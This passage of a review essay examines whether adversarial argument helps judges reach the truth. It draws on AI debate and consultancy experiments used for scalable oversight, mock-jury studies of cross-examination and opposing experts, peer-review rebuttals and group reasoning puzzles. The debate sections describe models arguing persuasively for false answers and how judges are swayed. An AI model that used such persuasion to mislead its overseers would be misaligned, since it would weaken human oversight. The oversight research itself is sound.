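The value of that protection again depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Across both groups, people were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when the consultant argued against it. If these rates stayed the same however often consultants argued for the truth, people would do as well with a consultant who did so 70% of the time as with debate, and better with a more truthful one.

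*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that consultants who could choose a side chose the right answer 88% of the time on questions about a hidden article. On those questions, judges were more accurate with a consultant than in debates where one side could also choose its answer.

Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. When told to play one of the human participants, with that person's background and beliefs, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters were told about the role and 77.3% if they were not. It is unclear why playing a person, sometimes one with mistaken beliefs, would make a model more accurate. These figures also don't show how much the debate contributed, because GPT-4o might have answered many of the questions correctly without it.

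### Starting beliefs about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. The study involved 507 people and ten scientific topics, including nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general belief, for example about whether humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with true and false beliefs roughly equal.

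Participants then chose between two more specific statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for research into such flights and gave up when they proved unworkable. Participants next read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden document and could not show that a quotation or fact was genuine, but they knew far more about the topics than most participants.

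People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate (p = 0.028), and their confidence rose by 10 points on a 100-point scale. After a consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although confidence rose by 16 points.

The debate result comes from only 92 of the 507 people, and guessing could account for much of their improvement. Tossing a coin would have raised their accuracy from 41% to about 50%. The 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy of 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 67%, so that figure alone doesn't show that they did better than chance.

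The individual changes are better evidence. Only 4 of the 38 people who were right at first changed to the wrong answer (*c* was 11%), whereas coin tossing would have made about 19 of them wrong. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 changed to the right answer (*r* was 35%). A gap that large between *c* and *r* would be unlikely (p of about 0.01) if people's changes had nothing to do with the truth. After a consultancy, *c* was 44% and *r* was 41%. Debate therefore turned a much smaller share of right answers into wrong ones than consultancy did but, as in the COVID-19 experiment, it did not correct more errors.

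The study has no control group of people who simply reconsidered their answers. The consultancy group also answered twice and did not improve, but it is a poor substitute because half of its members had heard only an argument for the wrong answer.

Members of two other groups also read a debate and answered individually before discussing the question with others. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The interval around the final figure is about 53% to 64%, which excludes the accuracy expected from guessing. In this larger sample the gain is 10 points instead of 16, and is probably the better estimate.

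Splitting the 324 by their general belief shows who benefited.

| General belief | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 181 | 65% | 70% | 12% | 38% |
| False | 143 | 28% | 44% | 28% | 33% |

People with a false general belief gained 16 points in accuracy and those with a true one gained 6, but the larger gain is weak evidence that the first group followed the better argument. They changed 28% of their right answers and 33% of their wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Their accuracy rose mainly because most of their first answers were wrong, and after the debate they were still less accurate than random guessing. People with a true general belief were much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. A debate may be easiest to follow for someone whose understanding of the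 subject is already roughly right.

With the two belief groups weighted equally, people changed wrong answers about 15 percentage points more often than right ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. So debate moved people towards the truth, but less reliably when they started with a mistaken view of the whole subject, and those are the people supporters of debate would most like it to correct.

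Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. If the debate had corrected their general belief, they should have done well on the second question too. They got 58.4% right, not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because people who answered the debated question itself scored about the same, 57.6%. But the interval around the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, which is consistent with both full transfer and none.

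Confidence can help identify the more reliable verdicts. People read a debate on the same question, either alone or before a discussion with other people. Across both groups, those who were at least 75% confident after reading it were right 74% of the time. The pattern was stronger in Khan and colleagues' study, where people gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right. An institution could accept such verdicts and check the rest further.

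Judges can also respond to things unrelated to the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which rhetorical style shifted verdicts by about 9 points towards the side that used it.

### Models as judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight language models as well. These are the results when the models judged without any assigned beliefs.

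| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy also hurt Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

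The study's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments, with weaker models, which do not. For the stronger models, much of that contrast comes from their higher starting accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 10.5% of its right answers after a debate, the same share as the 92 people in the main group, and corrected 18% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell 6 points because it had far more right answers to lose. If the 324 people had started at 85% accuracy and changed their answers at their actual rates, they would have lost about 8 points. This is only an illustration, because people who knew that much would probably have kept more of their right answers. Still, the comparison in the title doesn't show that people are better judges of debates.

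Carro and colleagues give a related explanation. They think debate helps most when it supplies facts that the judge lacks, and the training data for these models probably included most of the facts. Their human participants had not seen most of these facts before, and neither had the model judges that could not read the stories in earlier experiments.

Another problem was that the small open models strongly favored whichever side spoke first. Llama chose the right answer 83% of the time when the argument for it came first and 42% of the time when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Showing each debate in both orders reveals this bias but doesn't remove it. Claude Sonnet 4, when tested with assigned beliefs, showed no significant effect of order.

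To make the models start with mistakes, as many of the people did, the researchers told them to hold either a true or a false general belief. Among models with the false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. These changes are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models to answer from their assigned perspective and ignore their other knowledge, but also allowed them to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have judged the arguments badly, or it may just have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned perspective.

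### Panels of judges

Legal systems often use several judges instead of one, and Carro and colleagues tested whether that would help here. They sorted 216 of the people who had read a debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's majority vote. They formed the groups afterwards, so the members never met or voted together. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident votes counted for more.

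The simple majority did about as well as the arithmetic predicts. If three people judge independently and each has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least two are right is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.59, the formula gives 63%. When *p* is below one half, the same formula implies that the majority is wrong more often than its individual members. Groups in which most members held a false general belief reached only 42% after the debate, compared with 83% for the other groups.

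Discussion did not significantly improve people's accuracy. In one condition, 127 participants discussed the debate in small online groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose by 5 points. In another condition, each participant talked with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

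For models, the rule for reaching a decision mattered more. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, voting made no significant difference to accuracy. When the copies had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. The whole loss came from panels in which most members were assigned the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Scoring may explain part of this drop, because the researchers counted the panels that failed to agree, about 4% of the total, as wrong.

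Pressure to conform was strong in these panels. When the judges had to agree, 54% of those in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. When they didn't have to agree, the figures were 25% and 8%. Minority judges who were right seemed to give in more often than those who were wrong, but the difference was not significant, so it is weak evidence that false positions are more persuasive.

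Letting judges talk without having to agree raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in a panel of seven drawn from several different models, with varied personal backgrounds written into their prompts. Panels of seven identical models became slightly less accurate after discussion. Judges that make different mistakes can learn more from one another, but the experiment doesn't show whether the different models or the invented backgrounds caused the improvement.

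## Does cross-examination help jurors recognise flawed evidence?

Hearing both sides helps evaluators only if fair criticism sways them more than unfair criticism does. Courts have long assumed that cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness, has this effect on jurors. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", and Supreme Court justices have repeated the phrase in several opinions, according to Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*.

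### What the Supreme Court assumed

The Court relied on this view in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two young people blamed their serious birth defects on Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, and offered eight experts in support. The lower courts excluded the experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance was not the only test, and told trial judges to decide for themselves whether scientific evidence was relevant and reliable.

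The justices expected that judges would admit some weak evidence, and they named three protections against it: "vigorous cross-examination, presentation of contrary evidence, and careful instruction on burden of proof". The instruction tells jurors how sure they must be before they find for one side, but it doesn't help them decide whether a study is sound. For that, they have to rely on cross-examination and opposing experts.

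Flawed studies probably reach jurors. Austin describes an experiment in which Florida judges decided whether to admit a psychologist's research in a case about a hostile workplace. They admitted sound and flawed versions at similar rates, and those who rejected a flawed version seldom mentioned its flaw. In another experiment, mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence when they saw it in a trial than when they saw it elsewhere, perhaps because they assumed a judge had already checked it.

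### How a mock trial tests the assumption

Testing the Court's assumption requires at least four versions of the same trial. The expert's study is either sound or flawed, and the cross-examining lawyer either asks about the possible flaw or asks only about matters such as the expert's fee and credentials. Each mock juror sees one version and rates the study.

Suppose jurors rate the study from 1 to 7, and they give both the sound and the flawed version a 5 after the lawyer asks about fees and credentials. The invented ratings in this table show what might happen when the lawyer asks about the flaw instead.

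| Effect of asking about the flaw | Sound study | Flawed study | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Scepticism | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Some of each | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The test of sensitivity is whether asking about the flaw widens the gap between the sound and flawed studies. Statisticians call this an interaction:

interaction = (sound − flawed, when the lawyer asks about the flaw) − (sound − flawed, when the lawyer does not)

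In this design, when a lawyer suggests that a study lacked a control group when it had one, the expert says so. The experiment therefore tests whether jurors understand and use an honest answer, but not whether they would resist a clever lawyer who made a sound study look flawed.

### Experiments that named the flaw

An early test did not support the Court's assumption. In *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) gave mock jurors a hostile workplace case in which an expert described an experiment. They varied the experiment's construct validity, which is how well a study measures what it is meant to measure. They also varied two cues that are easier to judge, namely whether other scientists accepted the research and whether its setting resembled real life. These cues affected how valid the mock jurors thought the research was, but construct validity did not.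 Cross-examination did not make the jurors more sensitive to construct validity.

The jurors' reliance on acceptance by other scientists was reasonable, since someone who can't evaluate a method may do well to ask people who can. But the Court wanted cross-examination to help jurors evaluate the method themselves, and it had not done so.

Austin and Kovera got a better result with a simpler flaw and more extensive questioning. Student mock jurors heard an expert on eyewitness memory whose study either had or lacked a control group. Those who heard a lawyer question the expert at length about the method rated the sound study as more valid than the flawed one. Other students heard only an attack on the expert's credentials, and Austin's dissertation describes their ratings slightly differently in two places. In one, they rated both studies equally highly; in the other, they noticed the missing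 control group to some extent even without the questions about the method, which only increased the difference in ratings. In either case, those questions helped students tell the sound study from the flawed one but did not affect verdicts.

A missing control group may be unusually easy to spot. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) gave mock jurors either a sound study or one with a single flaw: a missing control group, a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result) or experimenter bias (researchers' expectations influencing their results). The jurors rated the flawed study lower than the sound one only when the control group was missing.

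Austin's own experiment tested whether cross-examination could help jurors recognise these harder flaws. New York City residents watched a video of a civil trial based on a real case. A boy had spent his school years in remedial classes because a psychologist had measured his IQ at 74 in kindergarten, one point below the cut-off. A later test found that his intelligence was average, and he sued the Board of Education for negligence.

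The 192 participants who heard the psychologist testify saw one of three versions of the IQ test. The test was sound in the first. In the second, the psychologist had tested only children who the school already suspected needed remedial classes, so she might have scored the boy's answers expecting a low result. In the third, the test gave less consistent results, with reliability coefficients (which measure consistency from 0 to 1) of 0.70 to 0.76 instead of 0.90 to 0.96.

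Some participants heard a lawyer ask about the psychologist's fee, her past mistakes and whether any test can measure intelligence. Others heard the same questions, then more from either the lawyer or the judge that explained reliability and experimenter bias and applied them to this test. In the version with possible bias, the psychologist admitted that the bias could have made the result invalid.

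The extra questions had no detectable effect on ratings of the test, on verdicts or on opinions of the psychologist, whether the lawyer or the judge asked them. The results below are averaged over the types of questioning.

| | Sound test | Possible examiner bias | Less consistent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality of the test (1 to 7) | 4.52 | 4.20 | 4.64 |
| Estimated chance that the Board was negligent | 52.6% | 63.4% | 52.3% |
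| "Cross-examination damaged the expert's credibility" (1 to 7) | 3.48 | 4.23 | 3.00 |

Austin, publishing as Chorn, and Kovera published the experiment in 2019, together with a study of 111 judges and 95 lawyers. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises the article as showing that all three groups were largely insensitive to scientific quality. That seems slightly too strong for the jurors. They were significantly more likely to think that cross-examination had damaged the psychologist when she might have been biased, and they leaned towards finding the Board negligent, though the evidence for that was weaker (p = 0.08). They responded this way whichever questions they heard, so they may have noticed the problem in her main testimony, which would have left less for them to learn from the extra questions.

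Jurors also had little reason to mark down the less consistent test, because Austin chose its coefficients to meet an acceptable standard and the psychologist described its reliability as average on cross-examination. Each combination of test and questioning had only about 21 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from cross-examination.

The result still gives little support to the Court's assumption. About 80% of participants correctly remembered whether the psychologist had expected a low score, and those who heard the extra questions were also told why that expectation mattered. Misunderstanding the facts or not hearing about the flaw therefore doesn't seem to explain why the questions had so little effect.

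### A strong expert against a weak one

Two experiments by Salerno and colleagues were more encouraging. In both, jurors could compare an expert who had a good study with one who had a poor study.

Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) summarises the first study, which Salerno and McCauley published in 2009. Fifty-five students heard a civil trial, half with cross-examination of both experts and half without. They sided more with the better expert after deliberating than before. The shift was larger among students less inclined to effortful thinking, especially without cross-examination. These students seem to have relied on discussion to find the weakness when no lawyer pointed it out. Cross-examination worked by lowering their opinion of the weaker expert.

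Austin points out that the lawyers questioned the better expert's credibility but the weaker expert's science. Jurors who simply marked down any expert whose methods were attacked would therefore have appeared to show good judgment. The result is also fragile because it comes from 55 students divided by type of trial and style of thinking.

The larger 2017 experiment, mentioned earlier for its definition of an accurate verdict, has the same limitation. Salerno and colleagues had 192 students, in 32 juries of six, decide whether chemicals at work had caused a man's colon cancer. One expert relied on a well-designed study of rats, while the other relied on a rat study that had no control group, used unrealistic doses and had not been peer reviewed. Every jury heard questions about both experts' credentials and fees, and half also heard a lawyer expose the three flaws in the weaker study. The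 students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after deliberating.

| Cross-examination | Strong expert, before → after | Weak expert, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and fees only | 4.64 → 4.76 | 4.88 → 4.36 |
| Also the weak study's flaws | 4.52 → 5.07 | 4.45 → 3.52 |

Jurors who heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally at first. After deliberation, the gap between the experts' ratings was 1.55 points, compared with 0.40 in juries that heard only about credentials and fees. The strong expert's rating rose, so jurors had not simply become more sceptical of experts.

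Salerno and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit because their jurors never deliberated. The credibility ratings support this, but the verdicts are less clear. On a 22-point scale that combined each juror's verdict and confidence, average accuracy rose by about 1.2 points during deliberation, whether or not jurors had heard about the flaws. A difference appeared only in a statistical model that also accounted for how much each juror enjoyed effortful thinking. In that model, discussion helped everyone when they had heard about the flaws, but not otherwise. Even after deliberating, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the better science.

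### Attacks with nothing behind them

Even if cross-examination helps jurors recognise flawed evidence, it could do harm by also discrediting sound evidence. Austin describes an experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990) in which a lawyer opened the cross-examination with a question that cast doubt on a witness's credibility. The witness either admitted the point or denied it, or the other lawyer objected and the question was withdrawn. Mock jurors found a psychological expert less credible in all three cases, but the question had no such effect when the witness was the alleged victim in a rape trial.

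This is some of the best evidence that jurors can fail to distinguish deserved attacks from undeserved ones. When a witness denies what a question implies, or the lawyer withdraws the question, jurors learn almost nothing except that someone chose to ask it. Austin suggests that jurors may have felt able to judge the victim's account for themselves but relied on cruder signs of credibility when judging the expert.

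Other research shows that the substance of the questions matters too. When an expert predicted that a defendant would be dangerous in future, questions about the reliability of such predictions weakened the testimony more than a general attack on the expert did. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019), jurors at a county courthouse found a forensic dentist less credible when he was questioned about possible bias. But neither experiment varied whether the expert's work was sound, so the questions may have made jurors more sceptical without helping them recognise flawed evidence.

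Cross-examination can even reverse an expert's effect on jurors. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, a 2024 systematic review, describes one study of a rape trial in which this happened. Critics objected that the questioning went further than a real court would allow and that the jurors did not deliberate. Studies of other kinds of trial have not found a reversal, so it is probably not typical.

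### Opposing experts

The Court's other main protection was contrary evidence, often from an opposing expert. Unlike a cross-examining lawyer, an opposing expert can explain at length what is wrong with a study and does not depend on the witness to admit it.

Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, tested this in three studies and found that a traditional opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all expert testimony. Austin describes two published experiments by Levett and Kovera, which varied both the quality of the first expert's research and what the opposing expert said about it:

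- The 2008 experiment used a child sexual abuse case. The first expert's research was either sound, missing a control group or confounded. Jurors who heard an opposing expert gave more verdicts for that expert's side, whether the first expert's research was sound or flawed. It made no difference whether the opponent discussed the research methods.
- The 2009 experiment used a sexual harassment case and research with or without a control group. Here an opponent who discussed the methods did help jurors rate the sound research above the flawed research. Their verdicts did not change accordingly.

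In other experiments, a second expert has damaged the first expert's credibility and lowered jurors' opinion of psychology as a science. Austin also cites a 1995 work by Cutler and Penrod, in which a single expert on eyewitness testimony made jurors more sensitive to how well the witness had seen the culprit. Two opposing experts made jurors more sceptical of the identification and less sensitive to how good the witness's view had been.

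These jurors' scepticism has some merit. If two qualified people disagree about a study and a juror can't tell who is right, the disagreement is a reason to be less sure. *Making Science Clear in Court*, an Association for Psychological Science overview by Kovera, offers the similar explanation that opposing experts led jurors to doubt that other scientists accepted the research.

If jurors become sceptical of any disputed evidence, a company with no good evidence could exploit this by hiring an expert to dispute a sound study. Jurors would trust the study less even if the criticism were worthless. This scepticism protects defendants against good science as well as junk science.

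Kovera reports one clear success, from an experiment she published with Jones in 2015. The opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw in the other study and how it undermined the study's conclusions. This made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the difference comes from how familiar the flaw is. Most people can see that a study of rats exposed to a chemical shows little unless it also includes unexposed rats. It is less obvious that a psychologist's expectations could change a child's score on a standard test, and a reliability coefficient of 0.73 means nothing to someone who has never seen one. In every case where cross-examination clearly helped jurors recognise a single flaw, that flaw was a missing control group. These successes are of limited value because jurors most need help with flaws they would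 not notice alone.

The visual demonstration suggests that explaining why a flaw matters can also help, but the New York jurors heard an explanation too, and it had little effect. An important difference is that the opposing expert in the demonstration connected each flaw to the conclusion it undermined, whereas the New York psychologist admitted only that her test *could* have been invalid. Jurors had no way to know whether her expectations had changed the boy's score by ten points or none.

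Having a second study for comparison may be just as important. Without one, it is hard to say whether a study deserves a 4 or a 5. Salerno and colleagues gave jurors a good study and a bad study of the same question, and the bad one had three flaws, whereas Kovera and colleagues usually gave them a single study with at most one flaw. No experiment described here varied the comparison, the number of flaws and the amount of deliberation separately, so it is unclear which made the difference.

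Results also depend on what researchers measure, since informed criticism has changed ratings of a study more often than it has changed verdicts. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, a 2021 study that did not vary the cross-examination, also found that jury-eligible adults could tell strong expert testimony from weak, but that their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference.

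That is not always a failure, because a verdict depends on all the evidence, and a juror may reasonably decide that the expert was wrong and the defendant is guilty anyway. In the New York trial, jurors were about as likely to find the Board negligent when the psychologist did not testify. If her testimony had so little effect on their verdicts, discrediting it could hardly have changed them.

### When the witness changes the answer

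In the studies discussed so far, lawyers argued about evidence that stayed the same. Cross-examination can also change what a witness says, and jurors then have to judge the altered testimony.

Cross-examination may sometimes help jurors recognise flawed evidence. Austin describes an experiment by Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson (1979) in which mock jurors watched witnesses identify a culprit, some correctly and some not. Compared with neutral cross-examination, leading questions made jurors believe accurate witnesses more and inaccurate witnesses less, although the jurors felt less confident that they could tell the two apart. Research on deliberate lies started later. Greathouse noted in *Does Cross-Examination Help Jurors Detect Deception?* that nobody had yet tested whether cross-examination helps jurors distinguish truthful testimony from false.

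The risk is greater with children. The psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne asked children cross-examination-style questions about events whose details the researchers knew. The children changed true answers as well as false ones.

The earlier rule for net gains applies here, with the child as the evaluator and cross-examination as the challenge. If a child is equally likely to change a true answer or a false one, and every change makes a true answer false or a false answer true, cross-examination makes the child's account less accurate whenever more than half of it was true at first. Most honest witnesses would start with well over half of their answers true.

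Sceptical questioning could mislead even perfectly sensitive jurors. Suppose a girl correctly says that a man took her into the kitchen, and after several sceptical questions agrees that it might have been the garden. The jurors don't know what happened, so they see only a witness who changed her story. They would be right to trust an inconsistent witness less in general, but here the questioning caused the inconsistency. A lawyer who wants to discredit a truthful child therefore has an incentive to ask such questions.

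### How far mock juries resemble real ones

The verdicts in these experiments have no legal consequences, and real jurors may try harder. The participants are often students, some of whom have studied research methods and may notice a missing control group more easily than most jurors would. Many experiments also shorten the trial a great deal. In *The Message or the Messenger*, from December 2025, mock jurors read short summaries of eleven witnesses' testimony about a real murder from the 1980s. Summaries let researchers control the evidence carefully, but they don't show a witness's hesitation under questioning.

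The most serious omission may be deliberation. Austin defended the omission on the grounds that jurors rarely discuss expert testimony and that verdicts change little during deliberation. But in the juries that Salerno and colleagues recorded, 41% of comments were about the experts, and four fifths of those were about the substance of their testimony. Those jurors were students, and their case depended almost entirely on two scientific studies, so real jurors with more evidence to discuss might spend less time on the experts.

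In one respect, mock trials probably make cross-examination look more effective than it is, because the experimenters who write the questions know exactly what the flaw is. Austin asked practising lawyers to write their own questions for the psychologist in the IQ case. Of the 29 who read that she had expected a low score, only 10 wrote a question about that expectation. Some also misread the reliability coefficients. One took coefficients of around 0.7 to mean that the test had an error rate of nearly 30%, which is not what they measure. Yet the lawyers rated cross-examination's ability to reveal the quality of expert testimony at 5.6 out of 7.

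## Do arguments move evaluators, or majorities and second looks?

An evaluator may change a verdict after a rebuttal for reasons that have little to do with the argument. The reviewer discussed earlier raised her score from 5 to 6 after the authors told her she had misread a figure. She may have checked the figure and found that they were right. But by then she could also see that the other reviewers had given the paper a 6 and an 8, and the conference had asked her to look at her score again. Any one of these could have been enough to change her score.

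An experimenter can separate these causes by adding them one at a time.

| What the evaluator receives | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|
| A request to answer again | A second look |
| The request and other evaluators' verdicts | A second look, or knowing that others disagree |
| The request, the verdicts and the reasons for them | Either of those, or the reasons |

Suppose 10% of evaluators change their verdict in the first condition, 15% in the second and 17% in the third. The reasons then added only 2 percentage points, even though 17% changed their verdict after reading them.

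### What conference records show

Conference records mix the effects of arguments, majorities and second looks. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) studied the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where reviewers could read the rebuttal and one another's reviews before settling their scores. Of 3,870 reviews, 245 ended with a higher overall score, 248 with a lower one, and 3,377 (87%) with the same one.

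Gao and colleagues then tried to predict whether each reviewer's score would rise, fall or stay the same. On their measure, perfect prediction would get 1 and always guessing "no change" would get 0.30. A model given only the reviewers' scores and stated confidence reached 0.53, compared with 0.34 for a model given only features of the reply, such as its length, politeness and specificity. A model given both reached 0.54. The best single predictor was the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the others. Gao and colleagues concluded that reviewers mostly conform to one another, and suggested showing reviewers the authors' reply but not the other reviews.

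But the gap would predict changes even if reviewers ignored one another. A reviewer who has misread a figure will often have given an unusually low score. If a good reply persuades her to raise it, she moves towards the others without deferring to them. She may also have found the reasons in the other reviews convincing. The measures of the replies were crude as well. The convincingness scores came from a model trained on arguments from web debate forums, so they could hardly reflect whether a claim about an experiment was true.

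At ICLR, Kargaran and colleagues also found that the strongest predictors of a score change were the reviewer's own initial score and the other reviewers' scores. Scores tended to rise after replies that offered evidence and stay the same after vague ones. *Paper Copilot* (2025) reports that the overall rating changed for 54.8% of papers at ICLR 2025. This is consistent with only a quarter of individual scores changing, because most papers have four reviews.

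But convergence between reviewers can't explain most of the score changes at ICLR. If reviewers were only moving towards the average, high scores should fall about as often as low ones rise, as happened at the 2018 conference. At ICLR 2025, 10,728 scores rose and only 640 fell. Authors' arguments would raise scores, but so would new experiments that improved the paper, or reluctance to reject a persistent author in public, since ICLR publishes its reviews.

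Scores rarely rose when authors left a review unanswered, but unanswered reviews may not be a fair control group. The figures from Kargaran and colleagues imply that in 2025, scores rose for 30% of the reviews that authors answered and 4% of those they did not. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reports a similar pattern at ICLR 2022, where scores rose for 18% of all reviews but less than 3% of those without a reply.

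But authors choose whether to reply, and those who think their paper has no chance often don't. Their reviewers may have been right not to raise a low score. The number of replies is also a poor measure of how hard authors argued. In the 2022 data, scores rose nearly three times as often when authors wrote many replies as when they wrote few, but an exchange may continue because the reviewer is already starting to agree. Kargaran and colleagues call their results correlational and note that they had no group of reviewers who could not see the other reviews. A conference could create one by randomly choosing which reviewers see the other reviews and which see only the authors' reply.

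### Experiments with expert reviewers

The trial by Liu and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of new evidence. Reviewers first saw a frozen graph and then the working one, and they worked alone without knowing anyone else's score. The researchers were looking for anchoring, a tendency to adjust too little from a first estimate, which could explain why so few scores change after rebuttals.

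They found no significant sign of it. The average overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, compared with 6.04 in the control group. The score for the paper's evaluation, which the graph affected most directly, rose from 1.91 to 2.39 out of 4, compared with 2.35 in the control group. Yet 39 of the 54 participants who saw the correction did not change their overall score. The large share of unchanged scores at conferences is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are stubborn, since many of them may have learned nothing that should change their overall opinion.

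The trial was too small to rule out anchoring in the overall score. Before the correction, a randomly chosen control participant had a 59% chance of giving a higher overall score than a randomly chosen participant from the other group (counting ties as half). Afterward the chance was 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 61%, which still includes the original 59%. The evaluation score gives stronger evidence against anchoring, because the chance fell from 64% to 49% and the interval of 38% to 59% excludes the original 64%. Real reviewers may also find it harder to change their minds, because they sometimes have to admit their own mistake, while these participants could blame a technical fault.

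Another experiment tested the effect of disagreement without any reasons. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 staff of American medical schools to score 47 research proposals. They then showed 247 of them invented scores, presented as other reviewers' and randomly set above or below the reviewer's own. These reviewers changed their scores 47% of the time. The control group could revise their scores without seeing anyone else's, and none of them did, according to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*. That group apparently had only about 30 people, so the true rate could be a few per cent, but a second look clearly doesn't explain the 47%.

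It may have been reasonable for these reviewers to give some weight to a colleague's score, because they believed that other experts had read the proposal, and grant reviewers typically agree only slightly more than chance would produce. It is harder to defend their lowering very good scores 64% of the time but raising very bad ones only 24% of the time, since the invented scores were no better as evidence in one direction than in the other. Very highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24% less often than others.

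*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) tested whether reviewers at ICML, another machine-learning conference, follow whoever speaks first in a discussion. Liu and colleagues report that the trial found no evidence of this. But following the first speaker is different from moving towards a majority, and in a real discussion the first speaker also has to give reasons.

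### When the truth wins

Psychologists have found much clearer effects of argument when people solve logic puzzles. In the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, and nothing behind the 4 could.

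People working alone solve this puzzle 10 to 20% of the time. Moshman and Geil found in 1998 that 70 to 80% got it right when they discussed it in small groups, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014). Later experiments found smaller but still large gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins" because one member with the right answer is often enough to convince the whole group.

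People might adopt the right answer only because the person who has it is the most confident. Trouche and colleagues ruled this out by using printed arguments. They gave 42 students three puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each student answered, then read one short argument by an anonymous earlier participant, so the students could not follow a majority or judge a speaker's tone of voice.

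Students corrected their answer in 18 of the 40 cases where they had answered wrong and then read an argument for the right answer. They abandoned a right answer in none of the 35 cases where they then read an argument for a wrong one. In the earlier formula, *r* was 45% and *c* was zero. A second look can't explain the corrections, because students who read an argument for the answer they had already given changed it in only one case.

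A further experiment tested whether people followed an argument's logic or just liked how it sounded. In the puzzle, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say it is impossible to know. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. When people read arguments for both answers, 21 of the 50 who were wrong switched to the right one. Trouche and colleagues then changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. That was impossible to know, so the same argument for "yes" was invalid, and only 1 of 26 people was persuaded by it.

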